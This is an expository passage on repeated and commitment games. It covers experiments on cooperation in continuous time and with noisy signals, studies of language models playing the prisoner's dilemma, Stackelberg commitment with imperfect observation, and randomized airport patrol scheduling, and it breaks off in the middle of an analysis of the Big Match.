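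| Temptation | Punishment | Continuous | Eight subperiods | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs differed widely, which the medians don't show. With eight subperiods, almost half of the pairs never cooperated at the same time, while about a third did so at least 75% of the time.

In continuous play, the computer assigned the starting actions at random, but 95% of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation eventually reached it, typically in about 3 seconds. When one partner defected, the other usually followed in about 0.6 seconds. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma are better off once they settle on cooperation, whereas in matching pennies, two players who could both see and react would keep turning their coins.

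When someone defected with more than ten seconds left, the pair went back to mutual cooperation 85% of the time, so the students were not using grim trigger. Most pairs then cooperated until the last few seconds, when one partner defected and the other quickly did the same. John Nash had predicted something similar in the early 1950s for a game of 100 rounds, including "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

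#### Cooperation with a known end

Everyone knew the period would end after 60 seconds, so backward induction implies that nobody should have cooperated in the version with eight subperiods. The condition on δ doesn't explain the results either, because it assumes that the game has no known last round. Friedman and Oprea suggest that players accept a small loss compared with the best possible strategy.

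A player may plan to cooperate until the end but respond to a defection after a delay of τ, measured as a share of the period. Compared with defecting just before the partner does, this player misses the extra temptation payoff for a time τ and also gets the sucker's payoff instead of the punishment payoff for a time τ. With payoffs of 18 for temptation, 10 for mutual cooperation, 4 for punishment and 0 for the sucker, the loss is (18 − 10 + 4)τ = 12τ points.

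When reactions are fast, a player loses much less by cooperating too long than by defecting too soon. With a reaction time of about 1% of the period, the loss from cooperating too long is 0.12 points, worth less than one cent in the experiment. With eight subperiods, it is 1.5 points. A player who defects much too early loses 6 points for each full period of cooperation given up, or about 3 points for half a period.

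Friedman and Oprea turned this idea into a formula for the median rate of cooperation. With x for the temptation and y for the punishment, it is

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y)

For eight subperiods, the formula gives 59%, 47%, 0% and 0% for the four versions of the payoffs, in the order of the table. The observed rates were 75%, 50%, 0% and 0%. But the researchers had chosen their assumptions partly to fit what they had seen, and other assumptions could lead to different predictions.

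They therefore ran new sessions, using a temptation of 18 and a punishment of 4, in which each student played with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 subperiods. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 subperiods, and 47%, 72%, 86% and 93% cooperation with 8, 15, 30 and 60. The results were close to these predictions. Cooperation did not get started with 2 or 4 subperiods, and with 60 it was nearly as high as in continuous play.

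### Fixed and random endings

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, found that a random ending doesn't always help cooperation when players can respond quickly. Experiments with separate rounds had usually found that it does. A random ending should help if cooperation depends on what the players can lose later, because they never know that a round is the last.

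Their participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, each played 23 games and never met the same partner twice. They could switch actions about six times a second. Mutual cooperation paid 1 point a second and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gained 2 and a lone cooperator lost 2. The games lasted either exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or a random time with one of those averages. The share of time that players spent cooperating was:

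| Length and ending | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, fixed | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| 60 seconds on average, random | 66.9% | 84.8% |
| 20 seconds, fixed | 63.3% | 79.2% |
| 20 seconds on average, random | 52.3% | 47.0% |

(These figures count each player separately, whereas Friedman and Oprea counted only the time when both partners cooperated.)

The type of ending made no clear difference in the longer games, but the random ending reduced cooperation in the shorter ones. A lack of future play doesn't explain this drop, since cooperation can be an equilibrium with these payoffs if players take one second to react and the average game lasts at least two seconds.

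Bigoni and colleagues think the difference comes from how people learn. In every version, players moved from always defecting to cooperating with partners who cooperated, but they did so most slowly in the short random games. Some of those games ended after only a few seconds, before a defector's partner had time to respond. The researchers estimated that players who always defected against a conditional cooperator earned an average of 0.48 points a second in the short random games, compared with 0.14 in the short fixed ones. Players still earned more from mutual cooperation, at 1 point a second, but its advantage was less clear to them in the short random games. In the last five games, about 15% of players in the short random version still always defected, compared with 1% to 7% in the others.

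In another version, the games had the same varied lengths as the short random games, but players were told each length in advance. Bigoni and colleagues compared the versions and concluded that variation in length and its unpredictability both slowed the move to cooperation, and that unpredictability had the larger effect.

Backward induction also mattered less with practice. Over the session, pairs in the fixed 60-second games learned to cooperate for longer, going from stopping an average of 18 seconds before the end to stopping 7 seconds before it. In the fixed 20-second games, the average went from 7 seconds to 4. By contrast, players in experiments with separate rounds usually learn to defect earlier.

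### What one false signal can do

In all these experiments, the players saw past actions accurately. If observations contain errors, a player can appear to have defected when it actually cooperated. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied this with a game that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The average payoffs, in points, were:

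| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 42.2, 42.2 | 11.8, 50.2 |
| Player defects | 50.2, 11.8 | 19.8, 19.8 |

With accurate observation, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 8/30.4, or about 0.26. Here δ is 0.9, so the players have plenty of reason to cooperate.

Now suppose that each player's action produces a signal that is wrong 10% of the time, and that both players see both signals. If they use grim trigger, each round of cooperation has a 19% chance of producing at least one false signal, which ends cooperation permanently. Cooperation therefore lasts about five rounds on average if the game continues. After discounting, the players gain only 37% as much over permanent defection as they would from permanent cooperation.

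Tit-for-tat has a different problem. Suppose Ann and Bob are cooperating when Ann gets a false signal that Bob has defected. She defects in the next round. Bob sees this and defects in the round after, while Ann, who has seen Bob cooperate, goes back to cooperating. They keep taking turns defecting and average 31 points each instead of 42.2. Another false signal will eventually break the pattern, but it can lead to mutual defection as easily as to mutual cooperation.

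#### When both players see the same signals

When signals are public, as when firms all see the same market price, players know when their strategies call for a response. If both are using grim trigger, each expects the other to defect after a bad signal and should therefore defect as well.

If both players were following the strategy, they know that the bad signal was false. They have to respond to it anyway, because otherwise a player could defect and pass it off as an error. But they don't have to respond every time. After a bad signal, a random draw that both players can see could decide whether they start defecting permanently.

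Defecting raises the chance of at least one bad signal from 19% to 91%, so a 6% chance of permanent defection after each bad signal is just about enough to outweigh the 8 points a player gains by defecting once. The players then keep about 91% of the benefit of cooperation, instead of 37%.

#### When each player sees a different signal

With private signals, each player sees only the signal about the other. Suppose again that both start with grim trigger and Ann sees a bad signal after the first round. She knows that Bob was supposed to cooperate, so the signal is probably false. Bob doesn't know that she has seen it, and there is a 90% chance that he got a good signal about her and will cooperate again. If Ann defects, he will probably start defecting too, so she does better by ignoring the signal.

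But if Ann ignores bad signals, Bob can defect without consequences. The players therefore cannot sustain cooperation if both are certain to cooperate at first and certain to respond to a bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues explain that any equilibrium with some cooperation must involve randomization, and they describe two approaches.

One approach is for each player to choose at random, at the start, between grim trigger and always defecting. A bad signal is then evidence that the opponent is a defector, which gives the player a reason to respond. The other approach is for each player to randomize in every round, with a higher chance of cooperating after a good signal than after a bad one. The players choose these chances so that the opponent does equally well by cooperating or defecting.

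The size of the difference follows from the payoffs. Defecting gains a player 8 points now. It also lowers the chance that the opponent gets a good signal by 80 percentage points, from 90% to 10%. The opponent's cooperation in the next round is worth 30.4 points to the player, whatever the player does. If d is the difference between the opponent's chance of cooperating after a good signal and after a bad one, the gain and the loss are equal when

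8 = 0.9 × 0.8 × d × 30.4

This gives a d of about 0.37. With accurate signals, the 0.8 becomes 1 and d falls to 0.29. If people played this equilibrium, they would respond more strongly to less reliable signals.

### Cooperation with accurate, public and private signals

Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 people at New York University play the game with accurate observation, public signals or private signals. Each person played in only one version. Games lasted about ten rounds on average, and the researchers matched their lengths across the versions. They also randomized the payoffs in the accurate version, so that only the information differed. These are the cooperation rates in the last four games:

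| | Accurate | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| All rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

Over all rounds, the cooperation rate with private signals was not statistically different from the rate with accurate observation or with public signals. Cooperation was higher with public signals than with accurate observation, but results elsewhere are mixed. Some experiments have found that a little noise increases cooperation, and others that it reduces it.

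The theory also mispredicted how people would respond to the signals. With accurate observation, the cooperation rate was on average 0.35 higher after a good signal than after a bad one. The difference was 0.25 with public signals and 0.30 with private ones. People responded most strongly to the most reliable signals, which is intuitive but the opposite of what the equilibrium requires.

The researchers then estimated which strategies the players had used. They took 15 strategies from earlier studies and calculated which mixture of them best explained the players' choices, allowing for mistakes. Combining similar strategies gives these shares:

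| Strategy | Accurate | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31.4% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Always cooperate | 2.4% | 19.6% | 3.2% |
| Tit-for-tat | 17.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Tit-for-tat, but respond only after two or three bad signals in a row | 26.3% | 34.5% | 12.3% |
| Grim trigger | 11.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Grim trigger, but respond only after two or three bad signals in a row | 6.9% | 2.5% | 18.7% |
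| Keep a running score | 0.0% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Other | 3.7% | 9.5% | 10.2% |

The running score starts at 0, rises by 1 after a good signal and falls by 1 after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the score is below 0, so an opponent with a good record can produce one or two bad signals without losing the player's cooperation.

Ordinary tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which respond to a single bad signal, together make up 29% of the estimated strategies with accurate observation, but only 4% with public signals and 9% with private ones. Many individual estimates are imprecise, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

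The high share of people who always defect may help explain how the others managed to cooperate with private signals. Suppose 27% of players always defect and everyone else cooperates in the first round. After one bad signal, the chance that the opponent is a defector rises to 77%, so a player has good reason to respond to the signal, much as in the equilibrium where players choose at random between grim trigger and always defecting.

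If the bad signal comes after three good ones, however, the chance that the opponent always defects is less than 1%. The signal is probably an error, though it could also mean that the opponent has started responding to a false signal it received. A running score suits both situations because it leads the player to defect after a bad signal in the first round but keep cooperating after one that follows several good signals.

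### Language models with shorter and longer records

A person may forget an old defection, but a language model given the full record has that defection in its input every round. Several studies from 2026 tested how this affects cooperation.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) first gave the models a record of only one round. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the actions L and R so that it did not resemble the usual descriptions of the game. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round.

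All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they responded differently to defection. GPT-4o defected after any other outcome, as in grim trigger. Claude defected only when it had cooperated and the other player had not. Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 cases even after that outcome.

When the researchers gave the models a probability that the game would end after each round, Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the probability rose, as theory suggests they should. Claude's and Llama's strategies did not change. Llama played grim trigger in this test, which was an equilibrium even when the chance of ending was 50%, because δ was then exactly at the threshold of 0.5.

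Letting the models see two past rounds instead of one clearly changed only how Claude responded to mutual cooperation. Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation when it could see just the last round, but when it could see two, it defected if the other player had exploited it in the earlier one. Four other models cooperated after mutual cooperation regardless of the earlier round.

#### When more history reduces cooperation

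Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, studied much longer records. They had copies of seven models, different from those above except for Llama 3.3 70B, play up to 500 rounds against each other. Each model saw the last 0 to 80 rounds and knew that there was a 99% chance of another round. The cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma were:

| Past rounds shown | GPT OSS 20B | Mistral 7B | Other five models |
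|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 82% | 3–54% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 94% | About 100% |
| 10 | 23% | 96% | 100% |
| 20 | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| 40 | 12% | 91% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated nearly fully when it could see only one past round. Longer histories made little or no difference to five models, slightly reduced cooperation in Mistral 7B, and nearly eliminated it in GPT OSS 20B. They reduced cooperation more often in the three other games tested. Across all four games, Liu and colleagues found reductions in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

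One explanation is that a short record limits retaliation. If a model sees only the last two rounds, an occasional defection disappears from the record after two more rounds. If it sees the last 80, the defection and any retaliation stay in the prompt much longer and can lead to more retaliation.

To check whether prompt length alone caused the problem, the researchers took 80-round records of a game about trust and replaced all but the last two rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation increased substantially in all five models they tested, although the prompts still contained 80 rounds.

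They also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from a different game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 85% to 100%. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative action, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more. It played against copies of itself, which also cooperated, so the results are little evidence of whether it would still respond to a defector.

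In a follow-up study, *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect comes from the training models receive after they learn to predict text. They compared three versions of seven small open models: the original, one trained on examples of good responses, and one also trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played for 200 rounds and saw either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Across six games with two actions, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 in those trained on examples and 11 in the fully trained ones.

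One game was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. With 40 rounds visible, the original models cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with 13–16% after training on examples and 9–12% after the full training. The original models' average rate hardly changed when the researchers varied the benefit of cooperating, so part of the difference may be that these models respond less to the details of the game, rather than being better at sustaining cooperation.

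### Language models and the last round

Telling a model when the game will end is a simple test of whether it cooperates because of what it could lose later. In a ten-round game, Pal and colleagues found that all five of their models cooperated throughout when told only that there would be at least ten rounds. When told there would be exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round, while the other four still cooperated in every round. People in similar ten-round experiments usually start to defect around the fifth round and rarely cooperate after the eighth.

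Liu and colleagues similarly tested their small models by giving them prepared records of earlier rounds. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 64% of the time when told there was a 99% chance of another round, and 61% when told the current round was the last. Cooperating in a last round cannot bring any later reward, so the incentives that make grim trigger work seem to explain little of the models' cooperation in this game.

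## A commitment game: when a first move is seen imperfectly

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the noisy signals were about earlier rounds. A player can also get a noisy signal about the current round if the other player moves first and leaves some trace of its move.

Moving first is often an advantage, which economists call the first-mover or Stackelberg advantage. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed two firms that choose how much to produce. If one firm commits to a large output and its rival sees this, the rival does best to produce less, and the first firm earns more than it would if both chose at the same time.

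Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens to the advantage if the second firm might misread the first firm's choice. In his example, each player chooses S or C. S is the output from Stackelberg's analysis, large for the leader and small for the follower. C is the output each firm chooses when neither can see the other's choice, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. The leader's payoff comes first:

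| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays C, which earns it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also plays C, so each gets 4.

If the follower sees the leader's action, its best response is to copy it. The leader can then get 5 by playing S or 4 by playing C, so it plays S. The follower ends up with 2 instead of 4, although it has more information. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) points out about a similar game that the follower is hurt because the leader knows the follower can see its action. If the follower could look without the leader knowing, the leader would play C and the follower would still get 4.

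### How a small error removes the advantage

Suppose the follower gets a signal, s or c, that matches the leader's action 99% of the time. Bagwell proved that the advantage then disappears completely in any equilibrium in pure strategies:

1. In such an equilibrium, the leader plays one action for certain, and the follower correctly expects it.
2. Both signals are possible after either action, so neither can contradict what the follower expects. If it expects S and gets signal c, it concludes that the signal is wrong.
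3. The follower therefore does the same thing after both signals.
4. Since its action cannot influence the follower, the leader plays C, which earns it 1 more.
5. The follower expects C and plays C, so each player gets 4.

The proof works for any chance of error, however small. It fails at the second step when the signal is perfect, because a follower who expects S and sees C can then only conclude that its expectation was wrong.

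The result also depends on the follower being certain of the leader's move before seeing the signal. In this game, the follower should play C whenever it thinks the leader is more likely to have played C than S. After signal c, this holds if the follower's initial probability for C was higher than the signal's error rate. For example, if the initial probability is 2% and the error rate is 1%, signal c raises the probability of C to 67%, so the follower should play C. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers nearly always have some initial doubt, because they cannot be sure of another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

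### An equilibrium that keeps the advantage

A leader can also create the doubt by sometimes playing C. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players randomize. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the error rate is small.

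With a 1% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium plays S with probability 0.99. Signal c can then arise either because the leader played S and the signal was wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, or because the leader played C and the signal was right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99. These probabilities are equal, so after signal c the follower does equally well with either action and is willing to randomize. After signal s, the leader almost certainly played S, so the follower plays S too.

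Let q be the probability that the follower plays S after signal c. The leader's average payoffs are:

- from S: 3 + 2 × (0.99 + 0.01q)
- from C: 4 + 2 × (0.01 + 0.99q)

The leader randomizes only if these two payoffs are equal, so q must be 0.96/1.96, or about 0.49. The leader then earns about 4.99, almost as much as with a perfect signal.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used software to check that the game has exactly three equilibria at this error rate. The remaining one is a mixed equilibrium in which the leader rarely plays S. Working out the payoffs gives:

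| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after s | Follower plays S after c | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | 0% | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| High commitment | 99% | 100% | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |

The high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the leader can still earn 4.5.

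Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the high-commitment one. But that equilibrium requires the players to randomize in exact proportions, and they have no strong reason to do so. The follower, for example, would also earn 2.01 by always playing S, but if the leader expected that, it would switch to C. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite work by Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag, who modeled players that learn or evolve over time and found that almost all the processes they considered led to both playing C.

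Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that the leader can also recover its advantage without randomizing if it has private information, such as its own production costs. Even a follower that knows the leader's strategy then can't be sure what the leader will do, so it has a reason to use the signal. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that small errors in the signals generally leave at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect signals almost unchanged.

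### What people do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with 142 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had slightly different payoffs but the same structure. The leader earned 4.80 German marks if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C.

In the versions with errors, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it inside an envelope, and then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal would be right. The experimenters wrote the signal on the outside and sealed the envelope. The follower wrote down a choice before opening the envelope to see the leader's actual choice. Players kept the same role throughout and never had the same partner twice.

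The number of leaders who chose S changed as follows:

| Error rate | Rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The high error rate discouraged leaders at first, as Bagwell's result suggests, but most learned to play S. Surprisingly, the leaders with a perfect signal ended up choosing S less often than those with a 1% error rate. Huck and Müller think that some of them got bored with such a simple game and tried C for a change.

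Leaders kept their advantage because followers mostly trusted the signal. In the versions with errors, followers who got signal s responded with C only about 8% of the time. Against a follower who always trusts the signal, S is the better choice for the leader whenever the error rate is below 25%.

The followers' trust in the signal was also reasonable. In the last round with a 1% error rate, one of the 20 leaders chose C. If followers had expected C that often, a c signal would have been right 84% of the time. An error would have been the more likely explanation for a c signal only if leaders chose C less than 1% of the time.

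Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached the high-commitment equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds are consistent with it, but there were too few c signals to tell whether followers were randomizing as the equilibrium requires.

In *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller ran a follow-up experiment and found that these results came from the signal's accuracy, not from the followers' knowledge that the leader had moved first.

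### When looking has a cost

In another version of the game, the follower can see the leader's action perfectly but must pay to look. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that even a tiny cost removes the leader's advantage in pure strategies. A follower who is certain of the leader's action has no reason to pay to see it, and a leader who knows the follower won't look plays C.

Randomizing can again restore the advantage. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01 in Bagwell's game and the leader plays C 1% of the time. A follower who doesn't look plays S. Looking gains it 1 point in the 1% of cases where the leader has played C, which exactly offsets the 0.01, so it is willing to look half the time. The leader then gets 5 from S and an average of 5 from C (6 if the follower doesn't look and 4 if it does), so it is willing to randomize and keeps its whole advantage.

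This solution isn't always available. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) studied contests such as lobbying, in which two sides spend money to raise their chances of winning a prize. Each side can spend any amount, and the leader has a single best amount whatever it believes about the follower, so it never randomizes. The follower can therefore work out what the leader has spent and never pays to look. As a result, the advantage disappears in every equilibrium, however low the cost of looking.

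Morgan and Várdy contrast this with tournaments, where the follower can pay to see the leader's result instead of its effort. A long jumper may know exactly how hard a rival will try but not how far the rival has jumped, because distance also depends on luck. Seeing the distance is useful, so if the cost is low enough, the follower pays and the leader keeps its advantage.

In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), the same two economists found that a small cost of observing the leader's move also removes the leader's advantage in many standard models of competing firms. The advantage returns if players are not fully rational, for example if they sometimes make mistakes but make costly ones less often, because the follower then has a reason to check what the leader did. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that the leader also keeps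 its full advantage in a mixed equilibrium of a contest where the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

Morgan and Várdy also published an experiment on this in 2004. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders in the experiment kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when it was expensive.

### Committing to a mixed action

So far the leader has committed to a single action. It can sometimes do better by committing to a mixed action and letting the follower know the probabilities but not which action was drawn.

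Suppose the leader in Bagwell's game commits to playing S 51% of the time and C 49% of the time. S is still slightly more likely, so a follower who knows this plays S. The leader gets 5 when it draws S and 6 when it draws C, for an average of 5.49. By moving closer to half and half, it can get as close to 5.5 as it likes. What the leader can earn therefore depends on what the follower knows:

| The follower knows | Leader's payoff |
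|---|---|
| Neither the leader's action nor any commitment | 4 |
| The leader's action | 5 |
| The leader's mixed action, but not the draw | Almost 5.5 |

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

The difficulty is to make the follower believe in the commitment. Once the follower is playing S, the leader would earn more by playing C every time. In a single round, the follower couldn't distinguish this from an honest draw of C. Over many rounds, it can compare the record with the promised probabilities. The leader then has to keep to its mixture to be believed, unless it has some other way of binding itself. (An opponent that adjusts its strategy after every round creates further possibilities, which come up in a later section.)

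### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Airport police face a version of this problem. They cannot guard everything at once, and an attacker may watch their patrols for weeks before choosing a target. The attacker can learn how often the police guard each place but cannot see the patrol planned for the day of the attack.

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints, and later that year to schedule dog patrols. The police had previously alternated checkpoints, so one in use one day would be closed the next. Anyone who knew the pattern could predict each day's checkpoints from the previous day's.

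For each time slot, ARMOR sets up a game in which the police are the leader and the attacker is the follower. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attack through each road could do and on the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The program also allows for several types of attacker with different aims and resources. It calculates the best mixed action for the police to commit to, assuming that the attacker will know it, and then uses it to draw a random schedule.

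In one illustration, the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads, and the third road matters much less than the other two. The program might choose the two important roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Each important road then has a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the third road has one 30% of the time.

Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint if they have information that ARMOR lacks. Frequent changes would alter the probabilities, so the program warns officers when they require an unlikely checkpoint or forbid a likely one.

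In the researchers' own model of the airport, three dog units with these weighted schedules did better than six units assigned to terminals with equal probability. Police also made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, although Pita and colleagues note that the arrests weren't a controlled test of the program.

#### A two-terminal example

Suppose the police have one patrol a day for two terminals, A and B. An attacker who strikes an unguarded terminal gains 3 points at A or 1 at B, and the airport loses the same number. An attacker who strikes a guarded terminal gains nothing.

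| Patrol guards A | Average gain from attacking A | Average gain from attacking B |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0 | 1 |
| 75% of days | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% of days | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The best mixture for the police is 75% at A and 25% at B, because any other lets the attacker gain more than 0.75 at one of the terminals. If they use it, years of watching don't help the attacker. Only finding out where today's patrol is would help, because the attacker could then choose the unguarded terminal and gain an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.

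This example is zero-sum, but real attackers and defenders may value targets differently. The police may also not know whether an attacker has been watching. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved that in a broad class of these games, the best mixture to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker sees nothing. The police can therefore use it whether or not the attacker has been watching. The result applies to the Los Angeles checkpoints.

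It can fail if guarding one target forces the defender to guard another. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of air marshals, who have to fly out and back. Suppose that one marshal can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4, with these payoffs:

| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff with a marshal aboard | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| Defender's payoff without a marshal | 9 | −3 | 0 |
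| Attacker's payoff with a marshal aboard | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff without a marshal | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The attacker never chooses flight 3 or 4. The defender much prefers an attack on flight 1 to one on flight 2. If the attacker knows the probabilities, the defender should put the marshal on the first pair of flights only half the time. This makes flight 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker sees nothing, the defender cannot influence the attacker's choice and has no reason to cover flights that nobody will attack. The marshal always takes the first pair, so the attacker chooses flight 2 and the defender gets −2.

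Such conflicts were very rare in the games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated for their experiments when the attacker could hit only one target, but fairly common when it could hit several.

#### An attacker who has watched for only a few days

The result for the Los Angeles checkpoints covers attackers who know the probabilities and attackers who have seen nothing. Many real attackers would have seen some deployments without knowing the probabilities. Watching for a short period can mislead them, as the records that Pita and colleagues give for five checkpoints show. During one shift, checkpoint 4 accounted for none of the deployments in the first week and about 14% in the second. An attacker who had watched only the first week might have concluded that the police never used it.

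In the two-terminal zero-sum example, such a mistake makes no difference if the police guard A 75% of the time, because both terminals are then equally good targets. But suppose the airport loses 10 points when terminal A is attacked unguarded, and everything else stays the same. The police now care a great deal about which terminal the attacker chooses.

If the attacker knows the probabilities, the police can guard A 76% of the time. The attacker would then gain an average of 0.72 at A or 0.76 at B, so it chooses B, and the airport loses 0.76 on average.

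Now suppose the attacker has watched for three days and assumes that the police will keep guarding each terminal as often as they did then. It chooses B only if it saw a patrol at A on all three days, which happens 44% of the time. Otherwise it chooses A, where the airport's average loss is 2.4. The airport therefore loses an average of 1.68, more than twice as much as it would against a fully informed attacker. The attacker loses only 0.04 on average by choosing the wrong terminal.

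Watching for longer helps very slowly, because 76% is so close to the 75% at which the attacker would be indifferent. Even after 1,800 days, or nearly five years, the attacker would still have about a 16% chance of choosing A based on the record.

The police can reduce this risk by making their preference for A more obvious. If they guard A 94% of the time, an attacker who has watched for three days will choose B in 83% of cases, and the airport's average loss falls to about 0.88. But B is then guarded less often, so the average loss against an attacker who knows the probabilities rises from 0.76 to 0.94.

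## The Big Match: a game that cannot be played well without remembering the opponent's actions

In repeated matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin every round is safe without remembering anything. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, changes one rule of matching pennies so that playing well requires remembering the opponent's past actions.

In each round, player 1 predicts whether player 2 will play Left or Right. Player 2 pays her 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. She can predict Right as often as she likes, but the first time she predicts Left, play stops and the result of that round becomes permanent. Game theorists call her two actions Top (predicting Left) and Bottom (predicting Right):

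| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Top | 1 now and in every later round | 0 now and in every later round |
| Player 1 plays Bottom | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

The players choose at the same moment and see each other's actions after each round. Player 1 wants a high average payoff over a long game.

### What player 1 can guarantee

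If player 1 can see player 2's current action, she answers Left with Top and Right with Bottom, and earns 1 in every round. If player 2 can see hers, he answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left, and she earns 0 in every round.

When neither player can see the other's current action, player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every round. Bottom then earns her 1/2 on average, and Top gives her an even chance of a permanent payoff of 1 or 0. Player 2 can do this without remembering anything. Player 1's problem is harder because she can play Top only once and has to decide when.

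If she knows how long the game will last, she can solve it with the strategy that Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman give in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*. When k rounds remain, counting the current one, she plays Top with probability 1/(k + 1). In a game of 100 rounds, she starts at 1/101 and reaches 1/2 in the last round. This makes her equally likely to stop in each of the 100 rounds or not to stop at all. If player 2 always plays Left, she is therefore equally likely to earn any whole number of points from 0 to 100, for an average of 50. The same is true if he always plays Right.

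She can also play well without remembering her opponent's actions if the game has a fixed chance λ of ending after each round. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) note in *Playing against a stationary opponent* that she then plays Top with probability λ/(1 + λ) in every round, which is 1/11 when λ is 10%.

Neither solution uses player 2's past actions, but both depend on how long the game is likely to last. Player 1 has to play Top with probability 1/2 if there is only one round, but with probability 1/3 in the first round if there are two. If she doesn't know the length, she therefore has no strategy that guarantees exactly 1/2 for every length. The most she can hope for is a single strategy that comes close to 1/2 in every long enough game, whatever player 2 does. In the rest of this section, her guarantee means the highest average payoff she can secure in this sense, or get as close to as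 she likes.

### Why a fixed schedule guarantees nothing

The simplest kind of strategy to try is a Markov strategy, which uses only the current state of the game and the round number. Player 1 has a decision to make only while play continues, so for her a Markov strategy is just a schedule, with one probability of Top for round 1, another for round 2, and so on. Every such schedule guarantees her 0:

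1. Player 2's actions don't affect the schedule, so he can calculate the chance that she will stop in any particular round.
2. These chances add up to at most 1, so the chance that she stops later than round n gets closer to 0 as n grows. He picks an n for which it is below some tiny number ε.
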